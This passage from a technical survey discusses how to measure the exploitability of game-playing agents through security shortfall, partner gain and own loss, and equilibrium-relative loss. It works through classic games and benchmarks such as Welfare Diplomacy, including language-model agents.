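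The method significantly raised the scores of 15 of 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition and significantly lowered none. Choosing at random is perfectly safe, since it never loses on average, but it came only 20th out of 25 in the original tournament because it never takes advantage of a weak opponent.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, study a stricter condition for repeated two-player zero-sum games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, summarise it as exploiting an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. If $v$ is the value of one game, the agent's expected total over $T$ games must be at least $Tv$ against every opponent. One algorithm achieves this by risking only what the agent has already won in expectation. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent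 never has winnings to risk, because the only safe policy earns exactly 0 on average against every move. The method works only in games where some mistakes lower the opponent's payoff even against a safe policy.

Later work has loosened the condition for games too large to solve exactly. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures the budget from what the agent's starting policy guarantees, which may be less than the value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the traditional condition is too strict, because in complex games even a strategy not designed to exploit anyone is likely to be exploitable.

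The budget calculation uses only the agent's payoffs, so it carries over to general-sum games, but the guarantee may be worth less there. In a zero-sum game, a competent opponent will not let the agent get more than the game's value, so an agent that secures this value has done as well as it could expect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff an agent can guarantee itself is only a third of what it would get from mutual cooperation.

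*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem and states that perfect safety would require only defection. This is true of a single round, but over ten rounds an agent can also be perfectly safe by defecting first and then copying its partner's previous move. This cautious tit-for-tat has no shortfall, because it cooperates only after its partner has, and so gains 5 before it first takes a risk. It earns 25 against ordinary tit-for-tat, as the two take turns defecting. But two cautious agents never cooperate with each other and get 10 each, while two ordinary tit-for-tat players, each with a shortfall of only 1, get 30 each.

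Even a much smaller budget can be enough, according to Roman and colleagues, because successful cooperation gains an agent more than it risked. An agent loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, so with a budget of 0.01 it can cooperate with probability 0.01. Suppose two such agents can see each other's probabilities, and each adds its expected winnings to its budget. They cooperate with probability 0.01 in the first round, then about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.61, and always from the fifth round on. Each expects a total of about 24, although neither risked an expected total below 9.99. If the agents could see only each other's moves, the first round would almost always end in mutual defection, and both would have used up their budgets.

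### Arguments for and against the measure

The shortfall's main advantage is that it requires little information. Crandall and Goodrich describe an agent that knows its own payoffs but not its partner's. Depending on what the partner does, one of the agent's actions pays 0.3 or 1, and the other pays 0 or 0.7. The security value is 0.3. If the partner's interests are opposed to the agent's, that is also the equilibrium payoff. If their interests coincide, both can get 1. In a third version, the equilibrium pays the agent 0.3, but it would get 0.7 if the two cooperated. An evaluator can compute the agent's shortfall without choosing an equilibrium, modelling the partner or knowing which of these games the agent is playing. But the measure therefore cannot distinguish an agent that has done as well as possible in the first game from one that has missed most of the available payoff in the second.

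A common objection is that the worst case assumes a hostile partner. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2023) notes that a maximin policy prepares for partners who would hurt themselves to hurt the agent, and calls the resulting play exceedingly conservative. In Bach or Stravinsky, the policy with no shortfall earns 4/3 against everyone, while always playing B earns 4 from a partner that maximises its own payoff and 0 from a hostile one. If the partner is hostile with probability $h$ and otherwise maximises its own payoff, always playing B earns $4(1-h)$ on average, which is more than 4/3 when $h$ is below 2/3. Ganzfried proposes an equilibrium concept along these lines, in which players are rational with a specified probability and may do anything the rest of the time. Computing such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and researchers know of no efficient algorithm for PPAD-hard problems.

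However, an agent can also get its worst-case payoff with a partner that isn't malicious. *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (2024) lists malicious partners alongside those who are unfamiliar with the game or prone to error. An agent that always plays B also gets 0 with a well-meaning partner whose developers trained it to meet at the Stravinsky concert. The objection that this measure assumes a hostile partner is therefore weaker when developers train agents separately.

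The low bar is harder to defend. In the negotiation over 100 units, the security value is 0, so any agent that refuses shares below its cost of 30 has no shortfall, whether it holds out for 20 of the 40 units of surplus or accepts 1 and leaves its partner 39. An agent that would accept a share of 20 does have a shortfall, since it would lose 10 on the deal. But the measure cannot detect a partner taking nearly all the gains. An extorted agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can likewise stay above its security value.

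The usual response is to treat the security value as a minimum and add a second measure. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) pairs security with efficiency, the ability to work with a partner inclined to cooperate to reach outcomes that leave little room for joint improvement. For general-sum games, Damer and Gini choose policies that must do well against both a predicted partner and a best-responding one, and must also limit losses in the worst case.

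Crandall and Goodrich's 2011 paper combines the floor and a target in one score, the level of compromise:

$$\ell_i=\frac{v_i^{\text{avg}}-v_i^{MM}+1}{v_i^{NBS}-v_i^{MM}+1}.$$

Here $v_i^{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's average payoff with a particular partner, and $v_i^{NBS}$ is its payoff in the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their security values. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. On this scale, the agent's security value in the negotiation is 0.30, and an even split gives it 0.50. An agent that gets nothing scores 0.833, one that accepts 1 of the 40 scores 0.842, and one that gets half scores 1. The score distinguishes the two agents with the same shortfall, but it requires the evaluator to name a partner and accept the even split as the standard.

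## What the partner gains and what the agent loses

An agent has the same security shortfall whether the partner that holds its payoff down makes a profit or pays a price for doing so. Telling these cases apart takes two numbers. Choose a baseline, a pair of payoffs $b_i$ for the agent and $b_j$ for the partner that represents how the two would otherwise have done. For any partner policy $\sigma$, let

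$$G(\sigma)=u_j(\pi,\sigma)-b_j,\qquad L(\sigma)=b_i-u_i(\pi,\sigma).$$

$G$ is what the partner gains and $L$ is what the agent loses. Without qualification, "partner gain" and "own loss" mean the values of $G$ and $L$ when $\sigma$ is a best response to the agent's policy. If there are several best responses, partner gain is the same for each but own loss may differ, so an evaluator also needs a rule for breaking ties.

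The partner's gain equals the agent's loss in a zero-sum game with a zero-sum baseline, but in a general-sum game one can be large while the other is small or negative.

### Exploitation, damage and benefit

Exploitation means the partner gains and the agent loses. Damage means the agent loses and the partner does not gain. A harmless benefit raises the partner's payoff and leaves the agent's unchanged, while a mutual improvement raises both. The table has an example of each, with the agent's baseline payoff listed first.

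| Outcome | Agent's policy | Baseline | Partner's choice | Partner's gain | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 (both cooperate) | Defect | 2 | 3 |
| Damage | Always B in Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 (both choose B) | S | −1 | 4 |
| Harmless benefit | Accept any share of the 100 units that covers its cost | 0, 0 (no deal) | Offer 30 | 40 | 0 |
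| Mutual improvement | Always B in Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 (they miss each other) | B | 1 | −4 |

Whether the partner's gain counts as harmless to the agent depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a deal creates a surplus of 40 and the partner takes all of it. The agent loses nothing compared with no deal, but compared with an even split it loses 20 and the partner gains 20, so the deal counts as exploitation under the second baseline.

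Researchers who train agents for social dilemmas usually think of exploitation as both a gain for the partner and a loss for the agent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that rational agents will exploit an unconditional cooperator, reducing its welfare to increase their own. They found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, run with low thinking effort, was cooperative enough for agents trained only on their own reward to exploit it.

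The partner's gain and the agent's loss can differ in size. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) test agents on a game called Coins in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players move around a small grid and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points, so the player who takes it gains half as much as the other loses.

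A partner that best-responds rarely causes damage, meaning harm to the agent that brings the partner no gain. If the baseline is a pair of payoffs that the agent's policy produces with some partner policy, the partner can always play that policy, so its best response never leaves it worse off than the baseline. It can cause damage only when its best response ties with that policy. A definition based only on best responses therefore excludes nearly all damage.

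Partners don't always best-respond. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives reasons that include faulty computers, unexpected preferences and a poor understanding of the game. He calls a combination of policies resilient if players who deviate do not gain, and immune if players who stick to their policies are not hurt when others deviate. In his example, several agents sit at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so the arrangement is resilient against coalitions of every size. But it is not immune, because if one agent leaves, that agent loses 1 and each of the others loses 2.

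*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* gives immunity a number. In that 2013 paper, a combination of policies is $(C,r)$-immune if no player outside the group $C$ can lose more than $r$ when members of the group deviate. With one agent, one partner and their current payoffs as the baseline, the smallest such $r$ is

$$\max_{\sigma}L(\sigma)=b_i-\min_{\sigma}u_i(\pi,\sigma),$$

or zero if no partner can make the agent worse off. The expression equals the security shortfall plus the gap between the baseline and the security value. For an agent that always plays B and usually gets 4, the largest loss is 4. The shortfall accounts for 4/3 of it, and the other 8/3 is income that no policy could have guaranteed. If every agent has the same baseline, ranking agents by their largest possible loss gives the same order as ranking them by shortfall.

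### The ten-round prisoner's dilemma

The next table compares four policies in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each against a best-responding partner. Cautious tit-for-tat, from the previous section, defects first and then copies its partner. The best response to it is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which gives each player a total payoff of 29.

| Agent's policy | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Gain, baseline 30 each | Loss, baseline 30 each | Gain, baseline 10 each | Loss, baseline 10 each |
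|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 27 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 22 | −17 |
| Cautious tit-for-tat | 29 | 29 | −1 | 1 | 19 | −19 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | −20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If the baseline is mutual cooperation, the partner exploits tit-for-tat by defecting in the last round, which gains the partner 2 while the agent loses 3. Compared with a baseline of mutual defection, the same play leaves both players better off. Under either baseline, the partner can exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

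Lowering the baseline from 30 to 10 adds 20 to every gain and subtracts 20 from every loss. The four policies therefore keep the same ranking on each measure, and only their labels change. This does not settle which equilibrium, if any, should supply the baseline.

In the always-defect row, relative to a baseline of 30, the agent loses 20 and the partner gains nothing, which counts as damage under the definition above. But the partner only protected itself, and the agent's own policy had already ruled out mutual cooperation.

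One remedy is to use what each policy earns against a copy of itself as the baseline. Always-defect then has a partner gain and an agent loss of zero. Always-cooperate still has a gain of 20 and a loss of 30, and ordinary tit-for-tat still has a gain of 2 and a loss of 3. However, two cautious tit-for-tat players earn only 10 each, so a partner that best-responds to cautious tit-for-tat gains 19. By partner gain alone, this policy looks almost as exploitable as always-cooperate, even though the agent also gains 19. An evaluator would also need the agent's loss, which is −19, to know that the partner took nothing from it.

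Lerer and Peysakhovich used separate scores for the agent's payoff and the partner's. Safety is the agent's payoff against a defector minus its payoff when both defect. This is the negative of the agent's loss when the partner is a defector and the baseline is mutual defection. IncentC is the partner's payoff from cooperating with the agent minus its payoff from defecting. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always-cooperate has a Safety of −10 and an IncentC of −20, tit-for-tat has −1 and 16, and always-defect has 0 and −10.

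In Coins, agents that had learned to maximise the two players' total reward scored −58 for Safety and −41 for IncentC. Lerer and Peysakhovich also built an agent that works like tit-for-tat. It cooperates by default and uses simulated play to estimate how much the partner gains each time it departs from cooperation. When the total gain passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. This agent scored −16 for Safety and 33 for IncentC. It earned 63 against a copy of itself, compared with 68 for the pure cooperators and 2 for selfish agents. Because the partner's gain triggers the punishment, the agent would not punish a partner that hurt it without profiting.

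These scores use only two test partners, so a different strategy could earn the partner more than either. Tit-for-tat's IncentC of 16 means that cooperating throughout beats defecting throughout, but defecting only in the last round earns the partner 2 more than cooperating throughout. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also trained a new partner to maximise its own reward against each fixed agent. The partner learned to exploit the pure cooperator and to cooperate with the agent that punished defection.

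### What a single score hides

It is tempting to add the gain and the loss together. The total is

$$G(\sigma)+L(\sigma)=\big[u_j(\pi,\sigma)-u_i(\pi,\sigma)\big]+(b_i-b_j).$$

Apart from a constant, this is the partner's lead over the agent. A partner that tries to increase its lead may act in a way we would ordinarily call spiteful. For example, if the agent always plays B in Bach or Stravinsky, such a partner would play S, so that both get zero, because playing B would leave it 3 behind.

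In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a partner finishes 5 points ahead of a tit-for-tat agent either by playing the best response, which scores 32 against 27, or by always defecting, which scores 14 against 9. Mutual cooperation would give each player 30. Compared with that, the best response exploits the agent mildly, as the partner gains 2 and the agent loses 3. Under constant defection, the agent loses 21 and the partner loses 16. The partner's gain plus the agent's loss is 5 in both cases, counting the partner's loss as a negative gain.

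Adding the two numbers also assumes that the players' payoffs have a common unit. A player's payoffs represent its preferences between outcomes, including uncertain ones. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, changes neither player's preferences. The game therefore doesn't determine whether one unit of the partner's payoff is worth more than one unit of the agent's.

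With a baseline of 30, gain plus loss is zero for both cautious tit-for-tat and always-defect. If we double all the partner's payoffs, the totals become −1 and −20, respectively. If we double the agent's payoffs instead, they become 1 and 20, which reverses the order.

Dividing the partner's gain by the agent's loss gives a ratio that does not distinguish a loss of 30 from a loss of 3. The ratio is 2/3 for both an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat, because each unanswered defection raises the partner's payoff by 2 and lowers the agent's by 3.

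Percentage gains depend on where the payoff scale starts. A partner that earns 50 when its baseline is 30 has gained 67%. If it also receives a flat fee of 10 for taking part, its baseline becomes 40 and its payoff 60, so the same gain of 20 is now only 50%.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports percentages like these for an asymmetric version of matching pennies. In the basic game, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ, so both do better by being unpredictable. Without a randomising tool, the models were predictable enough for the other player to gain between 15.9% (against Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 56.2% (against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) of its equilibrium payoff. With the tool, the gain ranged from −1.5% to 13.7%. It can be negative because the analysis picks the other player's reply using half of a model's choices and tests it on the rest.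 The payoffs were prizes, so zero naturally means winning nothing, but the percentages would not be comparable with those from a game that also paid a fee.

The table shows what happens to each score if we change the unit or the zero of one player's payoffs and convert the baseline to match.

| Score | New unit for one player | New zero for one player |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of gain and loss | Unchanged | Unchanged |
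| Ranking of agents by gain alone or by loss alone | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Size of that player's gain or loss | Changes | Unchanged |
| Gain plus loss | Changes, and the ranking may too | Unchanged |
| NashConv | Changes unless it is zero, and the ranking may too | Unchanged |
| Gain divided by loss | Changes by the same factor for every agent | Unchanged |
| Gain as a percentage of the partner's baseline payoff | Unchanged | Changes |
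| Gain as a share of a difference between two of the partner's payoffs | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last row offers a way to report the sizes of these gains and losses. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 20 more to each player than mutual defection. Divided by 20, the partner's gain is 1 and the agent's loss is 1.5 when the agent plays always-cooperate. When the agent plays tit-for-tat, they are 0.1 and 0.15. These ratios do not depend on the payoff scale, but comparing the partner's with the agent's still assumes, by convention, that the 20 is equally important to both.

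We can also alter the agent's loss without changing the players' incentives by adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on what the other player does. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proves that such additions and positive rescaling are the only payoff-by-payoff changes that preserve the equilibria of every game.

Suppose an insurer pays the agent 3 whenever its partner defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The payment does not depend on the agent's own move, so best responses, equilibria and the NashConv of every pair of policies do not change. But an agent that cooperates with a defector now gets 3 instead of 0. The partner still gains 2 by defecting, but this no longer harms the agent, so it is no longer exploitation. No measure based only on players' incentives to deviate can detect this difference.

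### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) introduced what appears to be the first benchmark to measure partner gain for language-model agents. It is based on the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players representing European powers negotiate in private and move armies and fleets to capture cities and regions called supply centres. Only one player can win outright. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player instead receives points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and tries to collect as many as it can before a fixed final year. Everyone can do well by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

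The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 70B, the rules, the state of the board and the recent messages, and asked for orders and new messages. They first had copies of each model play all seven countries, then replaced one or two countries with exploiters. If $\pi$ is the combination in which the tested model plays every country, their score is

$$E(\pi,\mathcal{C})=\max_{C\in\mathcal{C}}\;\min_{j\in C}\Big[u_j(\pi_{-C},\sigma_C)-u_j(\pi)\Big].$$

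Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of possible coalitions, $\sigma_C$ is the exploiters' policy and $\pi_{-C}$ is the tested model playing the remaining countries. The bracket is one exploiter's gain in points per year over the same country's average when the model played every side. The score is the smallest gain within a coalition, maximized over coalitions, so it is positive only if every member of some coalition gains. If the coalitions were the seven single countries and the exploiter could use any policy, the score would be the largest gain from deviating alone.

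The game is too large to search every policy, so Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter by hand. It starts by playing as GPT-4 and joins the peaceful negotiations. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, it switches to a conquest policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for ordinary Diplomacy without messages. When an exploiter holds more than ten supply centres, or two years remain, GPT-4 takes over again to disarm and collect points. The researchers had first tried prompting language models to exploit the other players, but that worked much less well.

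A single exploiter could profit at the other players' expense. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare when it played every country, but it did little to deter an attack. In one game, Germany was the exploiter and had captured an English supply centre. The copy of GPT-4 playing England, which had no units left, wrote in its private reasoning that Germany was upholding its non-aggression pacts. Later, the copy playing Austria noted Germany's aggression but still disbanded its last unit.

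Pairs of exploiters conquered more of the map than lone exploiters but scored lower, because they had to share the territory and the formula counts only the smaller of their two gains. Suppose a lone exploiter gains 8 points a year and two exploiters gain 6 and 3. The score falls from 8 to 3, although the total gain rises from 8 to 9. The conquest policy was also not designed for teamwork, which put pairs at a disadvantage. Mukobi and colleagues chose countries that did not border each other so that the exploiters would stay out of each other's way.

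Other definitions of a successful coalition would give different results. Halpern considers coalitions of up to $k$ players, so raising the limit from one to two could not lower the score, which would stay at 8 in this example. *Gamu Blue* (2024), which presents a tool for finding secure equilibria, requires that no coalition can raise the payoff of any of its members. Scoring by that condition would give the pair a 6. This makes sense if one member might sacrifice itself for the other, whereas the smallest gain is a better measure if each must have its own reason to join.

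Testing exploiters one at a time can miss exploitation that requires them to cooperate. In another of Halpern's games, each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets 1 if all choose 0. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Any other outcome gives everyone 0. When all are choosing 0, a player who switches alone reduces everyone's payoff to 0, including its own, so it damages the others without gaining. Two players who switch together each gain 1 at the others' expense.

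The Welfare Diplomacy score does not include the victims' losses, so a positive score does not necessarily mean exploitation in the sense used here. All six models left more supply centres unclaimed than a simple cooperative policy would have, and an exploiter would have harmed nobody by occupying them. The exploiter also used GPT-4 in its first and last stages, whichever model it faced, so part of its gain against a weaker model may reflect better play in general. The weaker model's low score against copies of itself would make that gain look larger.

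The evidence is also thin. Games often used more than three million tokens, so Mukobi and colleagues ran only five self-play games per model and one exploitation game per coalition. They warn that their confidence intervals are too narrow because the intervals leave out variation between exploitation games. Taking the highest of five noisy results tends to overstate the true maximum. The models date from 2023, and later work has used the game for other purposes. *DSGBench* (2025) included it in a broader test of strategic play, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used it with Gemma 4 31B to evaluate translation between players writing in different languages.

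## Choosing the equilibrium against which loss is measured

*A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) defines exploitability in a zero-sum game as a loss against equilibrium. The same formula works in a general-sum game once we name a reference equilibrium $e$, and it gives the agent's equilibrium-relative loss:

$$\text{loss}_e(\pi)=u_i(e)-u_i(\pi,\sigma^*),\qquad \sigma^*\text{ a best response to }\pi.$$

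*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) notes that equilibria can differ in value only outside two-player zero-sum games, so the choice of $e$ matters only there. The table shows the effect of this choice in Bach or Stravinsky. In the last column, both friends see the result of a fair coin flip and go together to the concert it selects.

| Agent's policy | Payoff against a best response | Loss against (B, B), which pays 4 | Loss against (S, S), which pays 2 | Loss against the mixed equilibrium, which pays 4/3 | Loss against the fair coin, which pays 3 |
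|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4 | 0 | −2 | −8/3 | −1 |
| Always S | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2/3 | 1 |
| B with probability 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |

An agent that always plays S loses half of what it could have had, loses nothing, or does better than the reference, depending on which equilibrium is the reference. Only the agent that randomises independently has a loss in every column.

Changing the baseline does not change the order of the three policies, but it can change how agents rank if an evaluator converts losses to percentages and averages them over several games. Suppose one agent always plays B in the concert game and always cooperates in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, while another always plays S and always defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, where every equilibrium gives a payoff of 10, the first agent loses 100% and the second loses nothing. With (B, B) as the reference in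 the concert game, their average losses over the two games are 50% and 25%. With the mixed equilibrium as the reference, the averages are −50% and −25%, so the first agent looks less exploitable than the second.

### Rules for selecting an equilibrium

The most lenient reference is the equilibrium that gives the agent its lowest payoff. A positive loss is then hard to dispute, because the agent did worse than it would have at any equilibrium. But in the negotiation over 100 units, the worst equilibrium nets the agent 0, so an agent that accepts any share covering its cost has no loss. If the reference is instead the agent's best equilibrium, which nets it 40, the same agent has a loss of 40. Both sides cannot meet this stricter reference, because their best equilibrium payoffs add up to 80 and there are only 40 units of surplus to divide. At least one side will therefore always appear to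 have lost.

Another option is to discard equilibria that are worse for everybody. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) does this in games such as the stag hunt by scoring models on whether they reach the Pareto-optimal equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. This leaves a single equilibrium in the stag hunt, but in Bach or Stravinsky both (B, B) and (S, S) remain.

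In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a general theory of equilibrium selection that uses two criteria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Risk dominance concerns how much a player loses by being wrong about the other player. In a two-player game with two actions each and two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

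Payoff dominance and risk dominance can select different equilibria. Suppose two hunters get 5 each from hunting a stag together, a hunter of hares always gets 4, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Hunting the stag together is payoff-dominant. Hunting hares is risk-dominant, because the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is $4\times4$ when both hunt hares and $1\times1$ when both hunt the stag. An agent that always hunts hares loses 1 against the stag equilibrium and 0 against the hare equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, which assumes that the players can trust each other to aim for the better outcome.

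In Bach or Stravinsky, neither pure equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, and the risk-dominance products tie, at $4\times1$ and $2\times2$. The theory's more general tool is Harsanyi's tracing procedure. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) describes it as a gradual change from a simple game to the real one. In the simple game, each player responds only to a prior belief about the other. The weight $t$ on the real game then grows until $t=1$, when the real game has replaced the simple one.

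If each friend starts by believing that the other is equally likely to choose either concert, the agent prefers B and the partner prefers S. At weight $t$, the agent acts as if the partner plays B with probability $(1-t)/2$, and switches to S when this falls below 1/3. The partner acts as if the agent plays B with probability $(1+t)/2$, and switches to B when this rises above 2/3. Both players reach their thresholds at $t=1/3$, and the procedure can continue from there to any of the three equilibria. Goldberg and colleagues note that the procedure gives a unique answer in almost all games, but this game is an exception. If the agent's payoff at (B, B) were 5 instead of 4, the partner would switch first and the procedure would select (B, B). If it were 3, the agent would switch first and the procedure would select (S, S). A small change in one payoff can therefore determine whether an agent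 that always plays S has any loss.

### Correlated equilibria and bargaining solutions

The fair coin is a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only its own part, and neither can gain by deviating from it. The coarse version described earlier is weaker, because it only rules out gains from deviations that players commit to before hearing their recommendation. Using a correlated equilibrium as the reference assumes that the players have a shared signal. It also doesn't settle which equilibrium to use, because a weighted coin gives a correlated equilibrium too. Across all correlated equilibria of Bach or Stravinsky, the agent's payoff can be anything from 4/3 to 4.

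Stastny and colleagues list four principles from bargaining theory for choosing among outcomes like these. Three start from the players' disagreement payoffs, meaning what they get if they fail to agree, while the utilitarian one adds the two players' payoffs. The table applies all four to Bach or Stravinsky, with disagreement payoffs of zero and shared coin flips allowed.

| Bargaining solution | What it selects | Payoffs (agent, partner) | Loss of an agent that always plays S |
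|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 3, 1.5 | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal outcome where gains are proportional to the most each player could gain | 3, 1.5 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | The Pareto-optimal outcome with the largest smaller gain | 2, 2 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | The largest total payoff | 4, 1 | 2 |

The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions compare one player's payoff with the other's, so they depend on the scale used for each player's payoffs. In the negotiation, the egalitarian solution gives each side a net gain of 20, and all agreements are equally good under the utilitarian one. If we double the numbers that represent the agent's payoffs, the egalitarian solution gives the agent 13⅓ of the 40 units of surplus, and the utilitarian solution gives it all 40. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still split the surplus evenly.

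These bargaining solutions also have drawbacks. Under the Nash solution, improving the available outcomes can leave a player worse off, and under Kalai-Smorodinsky, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the result. The result also depends on the disagreement payoffs. The egalitarian solution gives the agent 2 if the friends miss each other when they disagree, but about 2.44 if they fall back on their security values, which are 4/3 for the agent and 2/3 for the partner.

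These principles still rule out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues imagine a more lopsided concert game whose pure equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but no principle that ignores which player is which would select the second. An evaluator who used the agent's worst equilibrium could get a baseline of 1. Impartial principles disagree only when the game favours one player. In a symmetric version with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), they all select a fair coin flip between the two equilibria, if the players have a coin.

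A bargaining solution need not be an equilibrium of the game being played. All four solutions select mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player would do better by defecting. Loss is then measured against an agreement that the players would need a contract or a longer relationship to sustain. Whether falling short of such an agreement is also unfair is a moral question.

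### Why repeated play widens the range

Every equilibrium of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma pays 1 per round because the players know when the game ends. If they don't know, and later rounds matter enough to them, many other outcomes become equilibria. By the folk theorem, the players can sustain any pair of average payoffs that some mix of outcomes produces, as long as each gets more than its security value. They follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player to its security value for long enough to wipe out the gain. Stastny and colleagues describe such an equilibrium as a norm, with a standard of normal behaviour, a test for breaches and a punishment.

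If the partner always cooperates and the agent defects in two rounds out of three, the agent averages 13/3 (about 4.33) per round and the partner averages 1. Patient players can sustain a mix slightly more favourable to the partner as an equilibrium, so the agent's equilibrium payoff ranges from 1 to nearly 4.33 per round. Tit-for-tat earns 3 per round against a patient best-responding partner, so its loss lies between −2 and about 1.33. An agent that always cooperates earns nothing against such a partner, so it has a positive loss relative to each of these equilibria.

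The worst equilibrium gives the agent only its security value, so measuring loss against it sets the same low bar as in the discussion of security shortfall. If loss is measured against the agent's best equilibrium instead, it may consist of failing to impose terms that hardly any partner would accept willingly.

### Agents trained under different norms

When two developers choose different references, their agents may fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, repeated Bach or Stravinsky, the Coins game and a new bargaining version of Coins. In the new version, both players must step on a "Cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement coin". Collecting only Cooperation coins gives the highest total reward but favours one player. A more equal outcome lets the other player take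 some Disagreement coins without being punished.

Some agents learned by anticipating how their own behaviour would change what the other player learned. Others used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent that could pursue any chosen welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for both players together. One welfare function was utilitarian and another penalised inequality. When agents from separate training runs were paired, they typically cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and ordinary Coins. In the two bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. Sometimes an agent treated the other's adherence to a different norm as defection and punished it.

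Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, which have a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner follows a different function, such an agent picks again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in the set. In the bargaining version of Coins, a score of 0 means complete failure and 1 means the best outcome by at least one of two welfare functions, utilitarian and inequality-averse. A rigid utilitarian agent paired with a rigid inequality-averse agent scored 0.12. Making the utilitarian agent adaptive raised this to 0.91, and making the inequality-averse agent adaptive instead raised it to 0.69. The two rigid agents scored 0.92 when their roles were swapped, so the clash of norms was harmful in only one of the two role assignments.

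A drawback of accepting either norm is that an agent will end up following the inequality-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else. Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness. If the partner insists on S in Bach or Stravinsky, the agent gets 2. That is a loss of 2 if its owner preferred (B, B), no loss if the owner preferred (S, S), and a gain of 2 compared with going to different concerts. To say that the partner exploited the agent, we have to assume that the agent had a better claim to the utilitarian outcome. If its owner is indifferent between the two norms, the agent has lost nothing the owner cared about.

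Their theoretical argument uses "exploitable" in a second sense, for a policy that is not part of an equilibrium. Suppose each player insists on its own favourite equilibrium. Neither can then get more than it would at the other's favourite, where its policy was already a best response. In Bach or Stravinsky, this limits the agent to 2 and the partner to 1, and both actually get 0. A policy that does better against partners who insist has to give way to them, which gives other partners a reason to insist too. If an adaptive agent and its partner are both choosing B, the partner can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by insisting on S. If they are both already choosing S, the partner gains nothing by insisting. So exploitability in this sense also depends on the equilibrium from which the pair starts.

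Equilibrium-relative loss captures only one side of the tradeoff. It assumes that the partner adapts perfectly, so an agent that always plays B never has a positive loss, whichever equilibrium we choose. A developer who minimises this measure will therefore build an agent that always plays B. If the partner's developer builds one that always plays S, the friends never meet, just as when policies come from different equilibria. Language models can also fail to coordinate. The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists a 2025 comparison in which GPT-4 and other models did worse than people at this game, which is also called Battle of the Sexes.

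### Computing the reference

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) prove in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD contains search problems whose solution is certain to exist but may lie at the end of an exponentially long path. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), finding an approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows.

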